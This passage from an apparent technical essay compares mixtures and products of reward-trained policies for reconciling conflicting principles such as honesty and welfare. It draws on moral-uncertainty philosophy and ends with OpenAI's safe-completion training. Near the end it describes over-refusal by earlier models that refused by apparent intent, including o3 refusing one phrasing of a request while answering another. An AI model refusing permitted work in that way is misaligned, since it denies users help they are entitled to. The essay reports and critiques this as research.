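None of these three papers reports the variety of sampled answers among its main results, and none compares its product with a true mixture. Rewarded soups is not a mixture either, because it averages parameters into one new network. Shi and colleagues show that if the models differ only in a final linear layer, this is the same as averaging their logits, which is a product.

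The published scores do allow a rough comparison of average quality. A system that picks one model at random for each question has an expected score equal to the weighted average of the models' scores. For the TÜLU models with nearly equal weights, and for the three Qwen models with equal weights, this gives:

| Test | Mixture, calculated | Product, measured |
|---|---|---|
| TÜLU, general reasoning | 48.9 | 55.7 |
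| TÜLU, mathematics | 42.7 | 48.5 |
| TÜLU, toxic answers (lower is better) | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| TÜLU, coding | 31.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen at β = 0.5, helpful | 47.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen at β = 0.5, harmless | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen at β = 0.5, humorous | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen at β = 0.1, helpful | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen at β = 0.1, harmless | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen at β = 0.1, humorous | 47.3 | 54.1 |

The Qwen figures are approximate because the win rates leave out ties and the three models may have tied at different rates. The Qwen products also use MPO's learned weights instead of equal ones. Even so, the product is clearly ahead in seven of the ten rows. The large exception is coding, where it loses by about ten points. The product's lead over the mixture is smaller at β = 0.1, where the single-objective policies have moved further from the reference model.

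Products do well on these averages partly because of what the averages measure. Reasoning and mathematics questions have one right answer, the same for every model, which is the case where Hinton's inequality applies. A helpful answer can usually also be harmless and funny. None of the tests gives the same dilemma to two models trained on rival moral principles.

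## Mixtures: keeping each principle's preferred answers

A mixture is easier to run than a product. For each answer, a program picks one principle at random according to the weights and runs only that principle's policy, so the answer takes no more computing than usual. A product computed during generation has to run every model at every token. However, the developer of a mixture must store a separate policy for each principle.

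One draw should cover a whole conversation. If the program drew again for each reply, the model might tell a comforting lie in one reply and contradict it in the next. A program can also generate from the mixture one token at a time by averaging the policies' next-token probabilities, but it has to update the weights as the text grows, because fixed weights would let the model switch principles halfway through a sentence. Each policy's current weight is proportional to w_i times the probability it gives the text so far. With equal starting weights, if the first ten words are nine times as likely under the welfare policy as under the honesty policy, the welfare policy gets 90% of the weight for the next word.

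### Training one model to imitate several

To put a mixture into a single model, a developer can sample answers from each principle policy in proportion to its weight and fine-tune a new model on them. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y) over the training answers. For answers sampled in these proportions, that average is

Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π) + Σ w_i · H(π_i).

The entropies in the second sum don't depend on π, so imitation minimises the first sum. To find its minimum, write log(π_i/π) as log(π_i/π_mix) + log(π_mix/π), then average over each policy's answers and over the principles. This gives

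Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π) = Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π_mix) + KL(π_mix‖π).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π is the mixture.

With the arguments of the divergence in the other order, the minimum is the geometric pool. The weighted average of log π_i(y) equals log π_pool(y) + log Z, where Z is the overlap, so

Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖π_pool) + log(1/Z).

The mixture covers every principle's preferred answers because π_mix(y) is never less than w_i · π_i(y). KL(π_i‖π_mix) is therefore at most log(1/w_i), which is 0.69 nats for a weight of one half, however badly the principles conflict. Each expert's divergence from the pool has no such limit. For two Gaussian experts centred at −m and +m with variance σ², it is m²/(2σ²), which is 4.5 nats when m is 3σ and 50 nats when m is 10σ.

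*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes the pool as covering the intersection of the answers that the separate models can give, and the mixture as covering their union. Principle policies trained from the same reference policy with finite rewards can all give the same answers, so for them the difference is one of degree. The paper also shows how to add a further reward r, such as one for clear writing. If training maximises the expected value of r minus β · Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π), the best policy is

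π(y) = β · π_mix(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Imitation can go wrong if the new model is too simple to represent several separate peaks. Suppose we fit a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of the two experts above, with m at 3σ. The best fit has its centre at 0 and a variance of 10σ². It puts 25% of its probability within one σ of 0, compared with 2.3% for the mixture. Large language models are far more flexible than a Gaussian, but a poorly trained one might still blend two positions into an answer that neither policy would give. The new model also inherits any lack of variety in its teachers' answers. In the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, imitation of two other models accounted for all the variety lost on one training path.

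### The reward that would produce a mixture

A developer could also aim for the mixture through ordinary reward training. Each principle policy is π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β)/S_i, where S_i is principle i's own rescaling constant, the average of exp(r_i/β) over the reference policy's answers. The mixture is therefore

π_mix(y) = π_ref(y) · Σ w_i · exp(r_i(y)/β)/S_i.

Training on a single reward r gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), up to rescaling. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

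r_mix(y) = β · log Σ w_i · exp(r_i(y)/β)/S_i.

In the four-answer example, both constants are 2.63. The comforting lie and the blunt truth each get a reward of 0.35, the gentle honest reply gets 0.03, and the change of subject gets −1.97.

The formula is a soft maximum, the counterpart of the soft minimum that Montero and colleagues used to strengthen vetoes. When β is small, β · log S_i is close to the highest score that principle i gives to any available answer, and r_mix is close to the largest value, across principles, of r_i(y) minus that highest score. An answer then gets a high reward if it scores close to the highest score under any one principle, however badly it scores under the others.

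Leaving out the constants S_i makes the mixture's weights proportional to w_i · S_i instead of w_i, so the reward model with the larger constant can dominate the mixture. Adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores changes neither its preferences nor its own policy. But at β = 0.1, adding one point to every honesty score multiplies the honesty model's S_i by about 22,000, which in the example would raise its share of the mixture from 50% to 99.995%. Widening the spread of the scores also changes the shares. At β = 1, doubling every honesty score raises the honesty model's share to 86%.

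The constants differ from prompt to prompt, and at a small β they are as hard to estimate as the averages needed for a floor. If the estimate for one of two equally weighted principles is too low by a factor of two, that principle gets two thirds of the answers. Picking a principle at random avoids the need for an estimate, because each policy's probabilities already sum to one. Imitation is also less likely than reward training to lose a whole group of answers, because its training data include samples from every policy. Reward training may settle on a single peak, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded numbers.

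### What each principle loses

The mixture keeps one principle's favourite answers even when another principle scores them very low. For the four-answer example at β = 1, the results are the same for both principles:

| Policy | Chance of an answer that the principle scores −3 | Principle's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | −0.25 |
| Mixture | 35% | −0.13 |
| Geometric pool | 14% | 0.41 |
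| Summed-reward policy | 4.5% | 0.83 |

By both principles' scores, the mixture is much worse than either product and barely better than the untrained model. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 lowers the mixture's expected reward from −0.32 to −0.50, further below the reference policy's −0.25. Each policy raises its own principle's score, but the other policy lowers that score by more.

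The mixture can never beat the summed-reward policy on the total. As the first section showed, any policy's expected reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from the optimum. When the reward is the sum of all the principles' rewards, the optimum is the summed-reward policy, π_sum. The mixture therefore falls short of the maximum by exactly

β · KL(π_mix‖π_sum).

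In the example, the summed-reward policy reaches 0.73, the mixture −0.44 and the untrained model −0.50. The mixture therefore falls short of the summed-reward policy by 1.17, and at β = 0.1 the shortfall is 2.9. If the developer averages the rewards instead of summing them, the same argument shows that the mixture falls short of the geometric pool by β · KL(π_mix‖π_pool), which is 0.39 at β = 1.

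The proof assumes that the reward scores are accurate and that their total is the right thing to maximise. Anyone who prefers the mixture has to reject one of these assumptions. They might think that each principle should determine a fair share of the answers, that scores from different principles can't be added, that variety is valuable in itself, or that the reward models are unreliable.

### Fair shares and better bargains

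Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with the example of Jane, who is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should split her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory. A mixture divides answers in the same way. Over a million conversations, a principle with a weight of 0.4 determines the answer in about 400,000.

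Splitting works for Jane because neither donation undoes the other. In a second case, she should fund a fertility programme according to one theory and contraception according to the other, so an even split achieves nothing. Anti-malaria bed nets are better than the split on both theories, and Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that she should spend everything on bed nets. They therefore treat the proportional split only as the fallback in an imagined negotiation, where a representative of each theory controls a share of the money and the representatives can agree on any plan they both prefer to the split.

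When a choice can't be split, one version of their theory gives each representative a lottery ticket instead. In their example, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Under one theory, a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's, and under the other it is worth a quarter as much. An even lottery between the options the two theories rank highest has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9 (the paper's table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match its count of survivors). On either set of figures, both representatives would give up their tickets in exchange for blocking neither shaft.

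The gentle honest reply plays the same role in the four-answer example. It scores 1 on both principles, while the mixture's expected reward is −0.13. Giving each principle a fair share doesn't justify a mixture when another answer would be better by both principles.

Sometimes no compromise is available, as when the comforting lie and the blunt truth are the only possible answers. If the welfare and honesty principles have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then at β = 1 the mixture gives the blunt truth 10.5% of the time and the geometric pool gives it less than 2% of the time. Here the mixture does protect the principle with the smaller weight. It is less clear that it should, because the honesty principle then determines one answer in ten however serious or trivial the lie would be. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem with lotteries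 among people. In some cases, drawing one person at random and deploying the model with that person's ideal impact satisfies a majority's weak preference but imposes a disproportionate loss on a minority.

### Scores without a common scale

Suppose the developer multiplies every honesty score in the example by ten. The summed-reward policy then gives the blunt truth 99.8% of the time, and its expected welfare reward falls to −2.99. The mixture's expected welfare reward is now higher, at −0.69, because the welfare policy still writes half the answers. The shortfall proof still holds for the total.

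This protection also removes a reason to exaggerate. When reward models' scores are summed, a team that builds one of the models could gain influence by inflating its scores. In a mixture, inflating them makes that principle's policy more concentrated but doesn't increase its share. *Algorithmic Impact* likewise reports that the lottery among people is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misstating their preferences.

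A lottery isn't the only way to avoid comparing scales, however. Kaczmarek and colleagues settle negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

(u_1 − d_1) · (u_2 − d_2),

where u_i is theory i's expected score for the agreement and d_i is its expected score if the negotiation fails. In the four-answer example, an even lottery between the comforting lie and the blunt truth gives each side −0.5. The gentle honest reply improves on this by 1.5 for each side, so the product is 2.25, and no other answer or lottery does better. Multiplying the honesty scores by ten multiplies every such product by ten, which leaves the choice unchanged.

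One could in principle train a model on this rule by maximising the sum of log(E[r_i] − d_i) minus a KL penalty. The best policy would again be a product of experts, with each reward weighted by 1/(E[r_i] − d_i). Inflating a reward's scores would increase its gain and reduce its weight in proportion. Incomparable scores are a good reason not to add them unadjusted, but that alone doesn't favour a mixture over a product with adjusted weights. However, the bargaining rule needs each theory to provide meaningful differences between options, which a theory that only permits or forbids may not do.

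### Variety across users and for one user

A mixture can make a model's answers more varied over many conversations. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that sampling from a mixture of policies preserves diversity at the population level and counters the tendency to repeat a few high-reward answers. It describes this as particularly valuable for creative work. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes "distributionally pluralistic" models, whose answers, taken together, reflect an underlying population. This property is especially important when social scientists use language models to simulate people.

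When a mixture is used to simulate a population, its weights should match the shares of people who hold each view. If 30% of the population would tell the comforting lie, an accurate simulation tells it 30% of the time. If the weights instead represent a developer's uncertainty, such as a 30% chance that lying is right, telling the lie to 30% of users doesn't make the answers an accurate picture of anything.

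People who ask only once get one principle's answer and may never learn that another principle would have given a different one. The survey lists alternatives that suit them better, such as showing several answers side by side, writing a consensus statement or choosing the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences. Showing the answers together gives each user the variety that a mixture spreads over many users, but it isn't possible when the model has to take a single action, such as sending an email.

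A mixture's variety comes only from differences between its policies. At β = 0.1, each principle policy in the example gives its most likely answer more than 99.99% of the time, so the mixture almost always gives one of two answers. Weighting entropy and closeness to the reference separately, as Slocum and colleagues do, would add variety within each policy.

### When a reward model may be wrong

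The case for mixtures is stronger when we distrust the reward models. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies two rewards that conflict because at least one is confidently wrong. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the likelihoods of these two pieces of evidence. If they conflict because of a faulty assumption, every candidate for Alice's true reward makes at least one piece of evidence very unlikely, and rescaling the products is likely to produce garbage. A geometric pool has the same weakness when the distributions it combines barely overlap.

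Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviour instead. It simulates a batch of runs, with an agent pursuing one reward in a random fraction of them and the other reward in the rest. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find one reward that explains the whole batch. Repeating this produces a range of possible rewards.

An agent that follows any of these rewards produces, on average, a blend of the two original behaviours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe behaviour by counts of features, such as cakes made. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these counts, the agent does at least as well on average as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards.

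A mixture of policies has the same guarantee for any measure of quality, because its average quality is the weighted average of its policies' qualities. A product has no such guarantee. In a small counterexample from the paper, an agent can move to one of three states. Each reward alone leads it to a state with a feature that neither reward measures, but their sum leads it to the only state without that feature. If that feature is what matters, the sum does worse than either reward.

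Something similar could happen with language. The comforting lie and the blunt truth both answer the user's question, but it may be that neither reward model measures this. In the earlier version of the example without the gentle reply, each principle policy changed the subject less than 5% of the time, so their mixture would too. The geometric pool changed the subject 58% of the time.

The guarantee covers even the worst policy, so a mixture also keeps answers that a policy prefers by mistake. If the welfare model wrongly gives a dangerous answer a very high score, the mixture produces that answer almost every time it draws the welfare policy. In a product, a low honesty score might keep the answer rare. The mixture has the greatest advantage over a product when a score is wrongly low, as in the earlier example of a mistaken veto.

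Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD in a simulated kitchen. The agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but could not reverse any step. One reward gave toast a value of 1, and the other gave cake a value between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent also tried to keep its options open in case it later learned more, so the best plan was to make dough and stop. When given the sum of the rewards, it always made toast. Of the seven methods, MIRD and a variant of it had the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward least often, although they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

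A second test exposed a weakness in MIRD. One reward gave cake a value of 3, the other gave toast a value of 3, and both gave pasta a value of 1. If both high values were mistakes, pasta would be the right choice and the agent should save its flour. With MIRD, the agent made dough, because neither reward alone would lead it to make pasta. With the variant, which also simulates agents whose rewards take each feature's value from either source, the agent saved the flour. An ordinary mixture has MIRD's limitation, since it rarely gives an answer that none of its policies favours.

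These were small tests with known rules and two simple rewards. MIRD also lets an agent remain uncertain until it has more information, whereas a mixture commits it to one side immediately. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be to ask the user a question, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest for an assistant that can't tell whether Alice cares more about the price of a flight or its length.

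### Deciding moral questions by lot

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote by proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A theory with 51% of the credence therefore doesn't win every time. Each delegate also has a reason to bargain, since even a small group's favourite might win.

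A mixture has the lottery but not the negotiation, and Newberry and Ord's main example shows the difference. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and requires the pie, while the theories that make up the other 60% forbid it. Without negotiation, the lottery selects the pie 40% of the time. With negotiation, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which none of them strongly opposes. They think that maximising expected choiceworthiness, the rule behind summed rewards, would probably choose the curry too.

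Even after negotiation, a lottery can select an option that almost everyone rejects. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless you push a third person in front of it. If you have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it, there is a 10% chance that the lottery selects killing him. One of the three philosophers finds randomising plausible here, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

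Newberry and Ord solve this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they don't know the lottery won't be used. A developer could copy the last step by always giving the mixture's most probable answer. But without the bargaining, that answer will often be the favourite of the principle with the largest weight, and the other principles will lose the shares that the mixture was meant to give them.

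Lotteries also make a model inconsistent between conversations. Two people with the same problem may get opposite advice for no reason that either could accept, and a user who dislikes an answer can start a new conversation to try for another. In the four-answer example at β = 1, a user who starts five conversations has an 89% chance of getting the comforting lie at least once from the mixture, and a 20% chance from the summed-reward policy. At β = 0.1, the chance is 97% from the mixture and almost zero from the summed-reward policy. The developer could prevent repeated draws by permanently assigning each user a principle, but different users would still be treated differently.

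Separate lotteries can also miss chances to compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the choice of donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, Jenny lets the two people die and funds the work on extinction, so she follows each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory. Two separate coin tosses would produce that combination only a quarter of the time. A mixture that draws a principle for each conversation has the same problem on a much larger scale. Summed rewards do reflect the stakes,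 if the scores share a scale.

Some principles also lose much of their value when a model follows them only part of the time. If users know that a model tells comforting lies in a third of difficult conversations, they have less reason to believe its good news, even when it is true.

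## Multiplying prohibitions and mixing aims

A developer doesn't have to use one rule for everything. Principles that disagree about what to aim for can share a mixture, while answers that must never appear carry a penalty that applies whichever principle is in charge. The combined policy is

π(y) ∝ (Σ w_i · π_i(y)) · Π exp(c_j(y)/β),

where c_j is the score from prohibition j. It is near zero for permitted answers and strongly negative for forbidden ones. PRISM's shared negative policy also suppresses failures on behalf of every reward, but PRISM multiplies the policies for the aims as well.

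In the four-answer example at β = 1, suppose the developer forbids evasion and penalises the change of subject (D) by 5 points. Its probability in the mixture shrinks by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, before rescaling. The other three answers keep their proportions:

| Answer | Mixture | D penalised | A penalised after mixing | A penalised inside each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (comforting lie) | 0.353 | 0.366 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
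| B (blunt truth) | 0.353 | 0.366 | 0.545 | 0.360 |
| C (gentle, honest) | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.398 | 0.556 |
| D (change of subject) | 0.035 | 0.0002 | 0.054 | 0.075 |

D is all but gone, and the effective number of answers falls only from 3.3 to 3.0.

A score counts as "near zero" only if its magnitude is small compared with β. At β = 0.1, a score of −0.1 cuts a permitted answer's odds to 37% of what they were, and ten prohibitions that each give it −0.1 cut its odds by a factor of about 22,000. Log-sigmoid rewards level off towards zero without reaching it, so an answer with a 90% chance of being acceptable still scores −0.105. A developer who wants prohibitions not to affect permitted answers should set every score above some cutoff to exactly zero.

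### Vetoing before or after mixing

The last two columns of the table penalise the comforting lie by the same 5 points but give quite different results. They differ because the two sampling methods respond differently to a rejected answer. To veto after mixing, a program picks a principle at random, draws an answer from that principle's policy and keeps the answer with probability exp(c/β). If it rejects the answer, it picks a principle again. To veto inside each policy, it keeps the same principle after a rejection and redraws only the answer.

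Let V_i be the chance that an answer from principle policy i survives:

V_i = Σ π_i(y) · exp(c(y)/β).

Vetoing after mixing changes principle i's share from w_i to w_i · V_i, rescaled. The welfare policy puts 70% of its probability on the lie, so its V is 0.30, while the honesty policy's is 0.995. Welfare's share drops from 50% to 23%, and most of the lost share goes to the blunt truth. Vetoing inside each policy keeps both shares at 50%. The welfare policy then gives its second most likely reply, the gentle honest one, 85% of the time. When the developer penalised D, the order made no difference, because both policies gave D the same probability.

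The order matters far more when β is small. At β = 0.1 with the same penalty, vetoing after mixing produces the blunt truth 99.99% of the time, whereas vetoing inside each policy splits the answers almost evenly between the blunt truth and the gentle honest reply.

The two orders also require different training. To apply the veto inside each policy, the developer adds c to every principle's reward r_i and trains on the sum. To apply it after mixing, the developer trains one model to imitate the mixture, makes that model the new reference policy, and then trains on c alone.

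There is some case for reducing the weight of a principle whose favourite answer is forbidden. If π_i(y) is the probability that y is the right answer supposing principle i is true, then learning that A is wrong should lower one's credence in the welfare principle, and Bayes' rule gives exactly the weights w_i · V_i. But a principle policy is a poor guide to such probabilities, since its confidence depends on β, which the developer chose for other reasons. I expect most developers who use a mixture would want to preserve the shares. The previous section described negotiations over Jane's fortune, an idea Plant (2022) had explored earlier in *Wheeling and dealing*. In those negotiations, a theory whose preferred charity closed down would presumably keep its money.

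However, preserving each principle's share can waste some of it. If the developer forbids both the lie and the gentle honest reply, the welfare policy has few replies left and changes the subject 76% of the time. The overall rate of changing the subject is then 40%, compared with 9% when the veto is applied after mixing. A sensible compromise might be to skip a principle's turn when V_i falls below some minimum.

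### Which principles deserve a veto

The mixture's main weakness is that one badly mistaken reward model can produce a dangerous answer whenever its policy is drawn. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives an argument for absolute constraints that applies directly here. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, either we really do want that or the system is misaligned, and misalignment is far more likely. With a prior of one in a million for the first possibility and 1% for this kind of misalignment, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the system is wrong. A prohibition on the act therefore improves the system's expected behaviour, even if the prohibition isn't a true moral principle.

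The argument works only for acts we are already very confident we don't want. It doesn't justify a ban on comforting lies, which many thoughtful people would sometimes tell. Barrington also requires the prohibition to be well articulated, because a ban on killing might still let a system make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

Whoever decides what is prohibited can gain a lot from it. In the mixture, the honesty principle's expected reward is −0.13. If its supporters persuade the developer to treat comforting lies as forbidden, the reward rises to 1.42 with a veto after mixing and to 1.18 with a veto inside each policy. A veto inside each policy gives the blunt truth a probability of 36% instead of 54%, which limits the gain but doesn't remove the incentive to seek a prohibition.

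Welfare's supporters could respond by having the blunt truth forbidden too. The gentle honest reply then has a probability of 87%, close to its 89% under the summed-reward policy, and both principles are better satisfied than under the plain mixture. If the gentle reply is unavailable, the same two vetoes give the change of subject a probability of 88%. If supporters of every principle can have the replies they strongly dislike forbidden, the combined rule again behaves like a product and tends towards evasion.

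In practice, the developer usually decides whether a principle is a prohibition or an aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote its rule on illicit behaviour to prohibit "meaningful facilitation", meaning responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The rule allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted, actionable help. This seems a good model for a prohibition because it depends on what an answer would do, not on how a principle ranks that answer against alternatives.

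A developer could also require each veto to have support from principles that otherwise disagree. If a veto needed principles with 90% of the total weight, honesty alone could not rule out comforting lies, but a principle with 5% of the weight also could not rule out a serious wrong that the others do not rule out. A separate limit on how much of the reference policy's probability each principle can forbid would give minority principles a restricted veto, though someone would still have to set the limit.

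### When it is unclear whether an answer is forbidden

Absolute prohibitions are hard to apply under uncertainty. Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) considers a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure must we be that he isn't innocent?

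Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to when the risk of breaking a constraint rules out an act, and finds a problem with each. If any risk rules out an act, nearly every act is ruled out, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. If only certainty does, the constraint almost never applies. The third answer sets a threshold of risk, below which good enough consequences can justify the act. But two acts can each fall just below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it, so each is permissible but doing both is not. Huemer applies this to criminal trials, where a court that convicts on less than certainty will eventually punish an innocent person, even if each verdict meets the court's standard.

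A language model has the court's problem on a larger scale. If the threshold is 1%, a service could give a million answers that each have a 0.9% chance of being forbidden. All of them would pass, and about 9,000 would break the rule. One defence of thresholds is that they should apply to each person separately, because the constraint protects individuals from what each of them could object to. This defence works better for the skier than for an answer that might help somebody harm strangers.

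Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to explain where a threshold could come from. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house on the afternoon of a big game. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 to you and the game 20. Keeping a promise counts as plus infinity and breaking one as minus infinity. If the chance that you promised is p, painting is certain to achieve a value of at least 5 and achieves any higher value with probability p. The game achieves a value of up to 20 with probability 1 − p and never achieves more. Once p reaches one half, painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some. Choosing the game would then be irrational for anyone who prefers more value to less.

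The argument works only if keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. It also gives a threshold much too high for a chatbot, since nobody would accept a 49% chance that an answer helps to build a weapon. Lazar's *In dubious battle*, on the ethics of killing, rejects a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt and proposes fitting duties into decision theory instead.

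The combined rule can act as a smooth threshold. If p is the probability that an answer is forbidden, the developer can set c = log(1 − p), which multiplies the answer's probability by (1 − p)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a 1% risk leaves 90% of the answer's original probability, a 10% risk leaves 35% and a 50% risk leaves 0.1%. The answer is vetoed completely only when p = 1. The penalty doesn't depend on severity, so a 10% risk of rudeness lowers an answer's probability as much as a 10% risk of mass murder.

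Barrington's proposal takes severity into account. An agent multiplies the weight of each possible violation by its probability, adds the results, and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some unit. It then compares acts on the rounded totals and uses ordinary expected value only to break ties. If one death has a weight of 1 and the unit is 1, a 0.1% risk of one death rounds to zero, so driving to the shops is permissible. A 0.1% risk of a million deaths comes to 1,000 and counts in full. Rounding the probabilities instead would treat the two risks alike.

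To stop an agent from splitting a large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests using a finer unit once the agent has already taken some risk. For a deployed model, this would mean keeping a running total across conversations, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't do.

Even so, constraints with very large weights could dominate decisions despite only a tiny probability of breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents. Rounding helps only if the weights are finite and not too large. At a weight of a trillion, a one-in-a-billion risk still has an expected weight of 1,000.

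### Multiplying gains instead of probabilities

Bargaining is another way to protect principles that share a decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining rule from the previous section, but raise each theory's gain, u_i − d_i, to the power of one's credence in the theory, p_i. The rule then maximises the Nash product

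Π (u_i − d_i)^(p_i).

Like a geometric pool, this is a product whose exponents sum to one, and splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing.

But the two rules multiply different things. For each answer separately, a geometric pool multiplies the probabilities that the principle policies give it. The Nash product multiplies one number per theory, the theory's expected gain from the whole policy. Suppose a theory scores some answer at −100 and the policy gives that answer once in 10,000 conversations. This lowers the theory's expected score by about 0.01, so the Nash product hardly changes if d_i stays fixed. In a geometric pool with a weight of one half and β = 1, the same score cuts the answer's odds against one scored at 0 by a factor of exp(50). Under Nash bargaining, a theory can block an agreement that leaves it worse off overall, but it can't veto single answers.

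With two options, the Nash rule can reproduce a lottery. Suppose the comforting lie and the blunt truth are the only answers, d_i is each theory's worst score, and welfare and honesty have credences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy lies with probability λ, welfare gains 5λ and honesty gains 5(1 − λ). The product is proportional to λ^0.9 · (1 − λ)^0.1, which is highest at λ = 0.9. The policy therefore tells the blunt truth 10% of the time, about as often as a mixture at β = 1 and much more often than the corresponding geometric pool. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general result for two theories that disagree about two options.

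If the gentle honest reply is available, the rule chooses it outright for any credence in welfare from 20% to 80%. At 90%, the rule chooses a 50/50 lottery between that reply and the lie, even though the lie scores −3 on honesty.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the product uses only expected scores. The rule is therefore indifferent between an option that is safe according to every theory and a gamble that would end either superbly or disastrously according to every theory, if their expected scores are the same. That seems to disqualify the rule as a replacement for prohibitions, though it could still replace the lottery among answers that the prohibitions permit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that the rule is somewhat less prone to domination by low-credence, high-stakes theories than maximising expected choiceworthiness is, but isn't immune. On balance, they tentatively prefer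 at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, in which theories' scores are first put on a common scale.

One of their examples shows how forbidden options can distort that scale. A grant-maker compares unconditional cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism and disease control. A theory that counts all species scores them 10, 20 and 15, and a theory that counts only humans scores them 10, 0 and 9. A fourth proposal is to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines, which the first theory scores at −50 and the second at 0. If the grant-maker divides each theory's scores by their range, the first theory's range grows from 10 to 70 while the second's stays at 10. The first theory loses six sevenths of its influence over the other three proposals because it gives a very low score to one that nobody would fund.

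Standardising rewards over a group of sampled answers has the same flaw. If the group includes a forbidden answer that scores very low on one principle, that score widens the spread, and the principle has less effect on the choice among the other answers. A developer who combines prohibitions with standardised aims should measure the spread over permitted answers only.

### Training on gated rewards

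Several published schemes train a model to be helpful within safety limits. They have only one broad aim, so they test the prohibitions and leave the mixture untested. The best documented is safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues give every answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and reward it with

r = h · s.

Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned mainly when to refuse, based on the user's apparent intent. Under the combined rule, this is like penalising every answer except a refusal once the prompt looks harmful. In the four-answer example, a prohibition that wrongly penalises A, B and C by 5 points each raises the probability of the change of subject from 3.5% to 84%. Scoring the answer instead of the prompt leaves room for a partial reply. Yuan and colleagues show that the older approach was fragile. When asked in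 two ways for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 answered the technical-sounding request in full and refused the blunter one.

Multiplying scores is different from multiplying policies. With a KL penalty, the best policy for the reward h · s would be π_ref · exp(h · s/β), so a completely unsafe answer would score zero but keep some probability. A safe but useless answer also scores zero, so the gate alone gives a model no reason to refuse. Yuan and colleagues address this by counting indirect help in h, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer alternative. A mild violation can still score higher than a safe answer, as when the violation has h = 1 and s = 0.6 and the safe answer has h = 0.5. Training on log(h · s) would instead give π_ref · (h · s)^(1/β), a true product with an absolute veto at s = 0.

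One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and another compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the first comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on other prompts. Among safe answers, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2.

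Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
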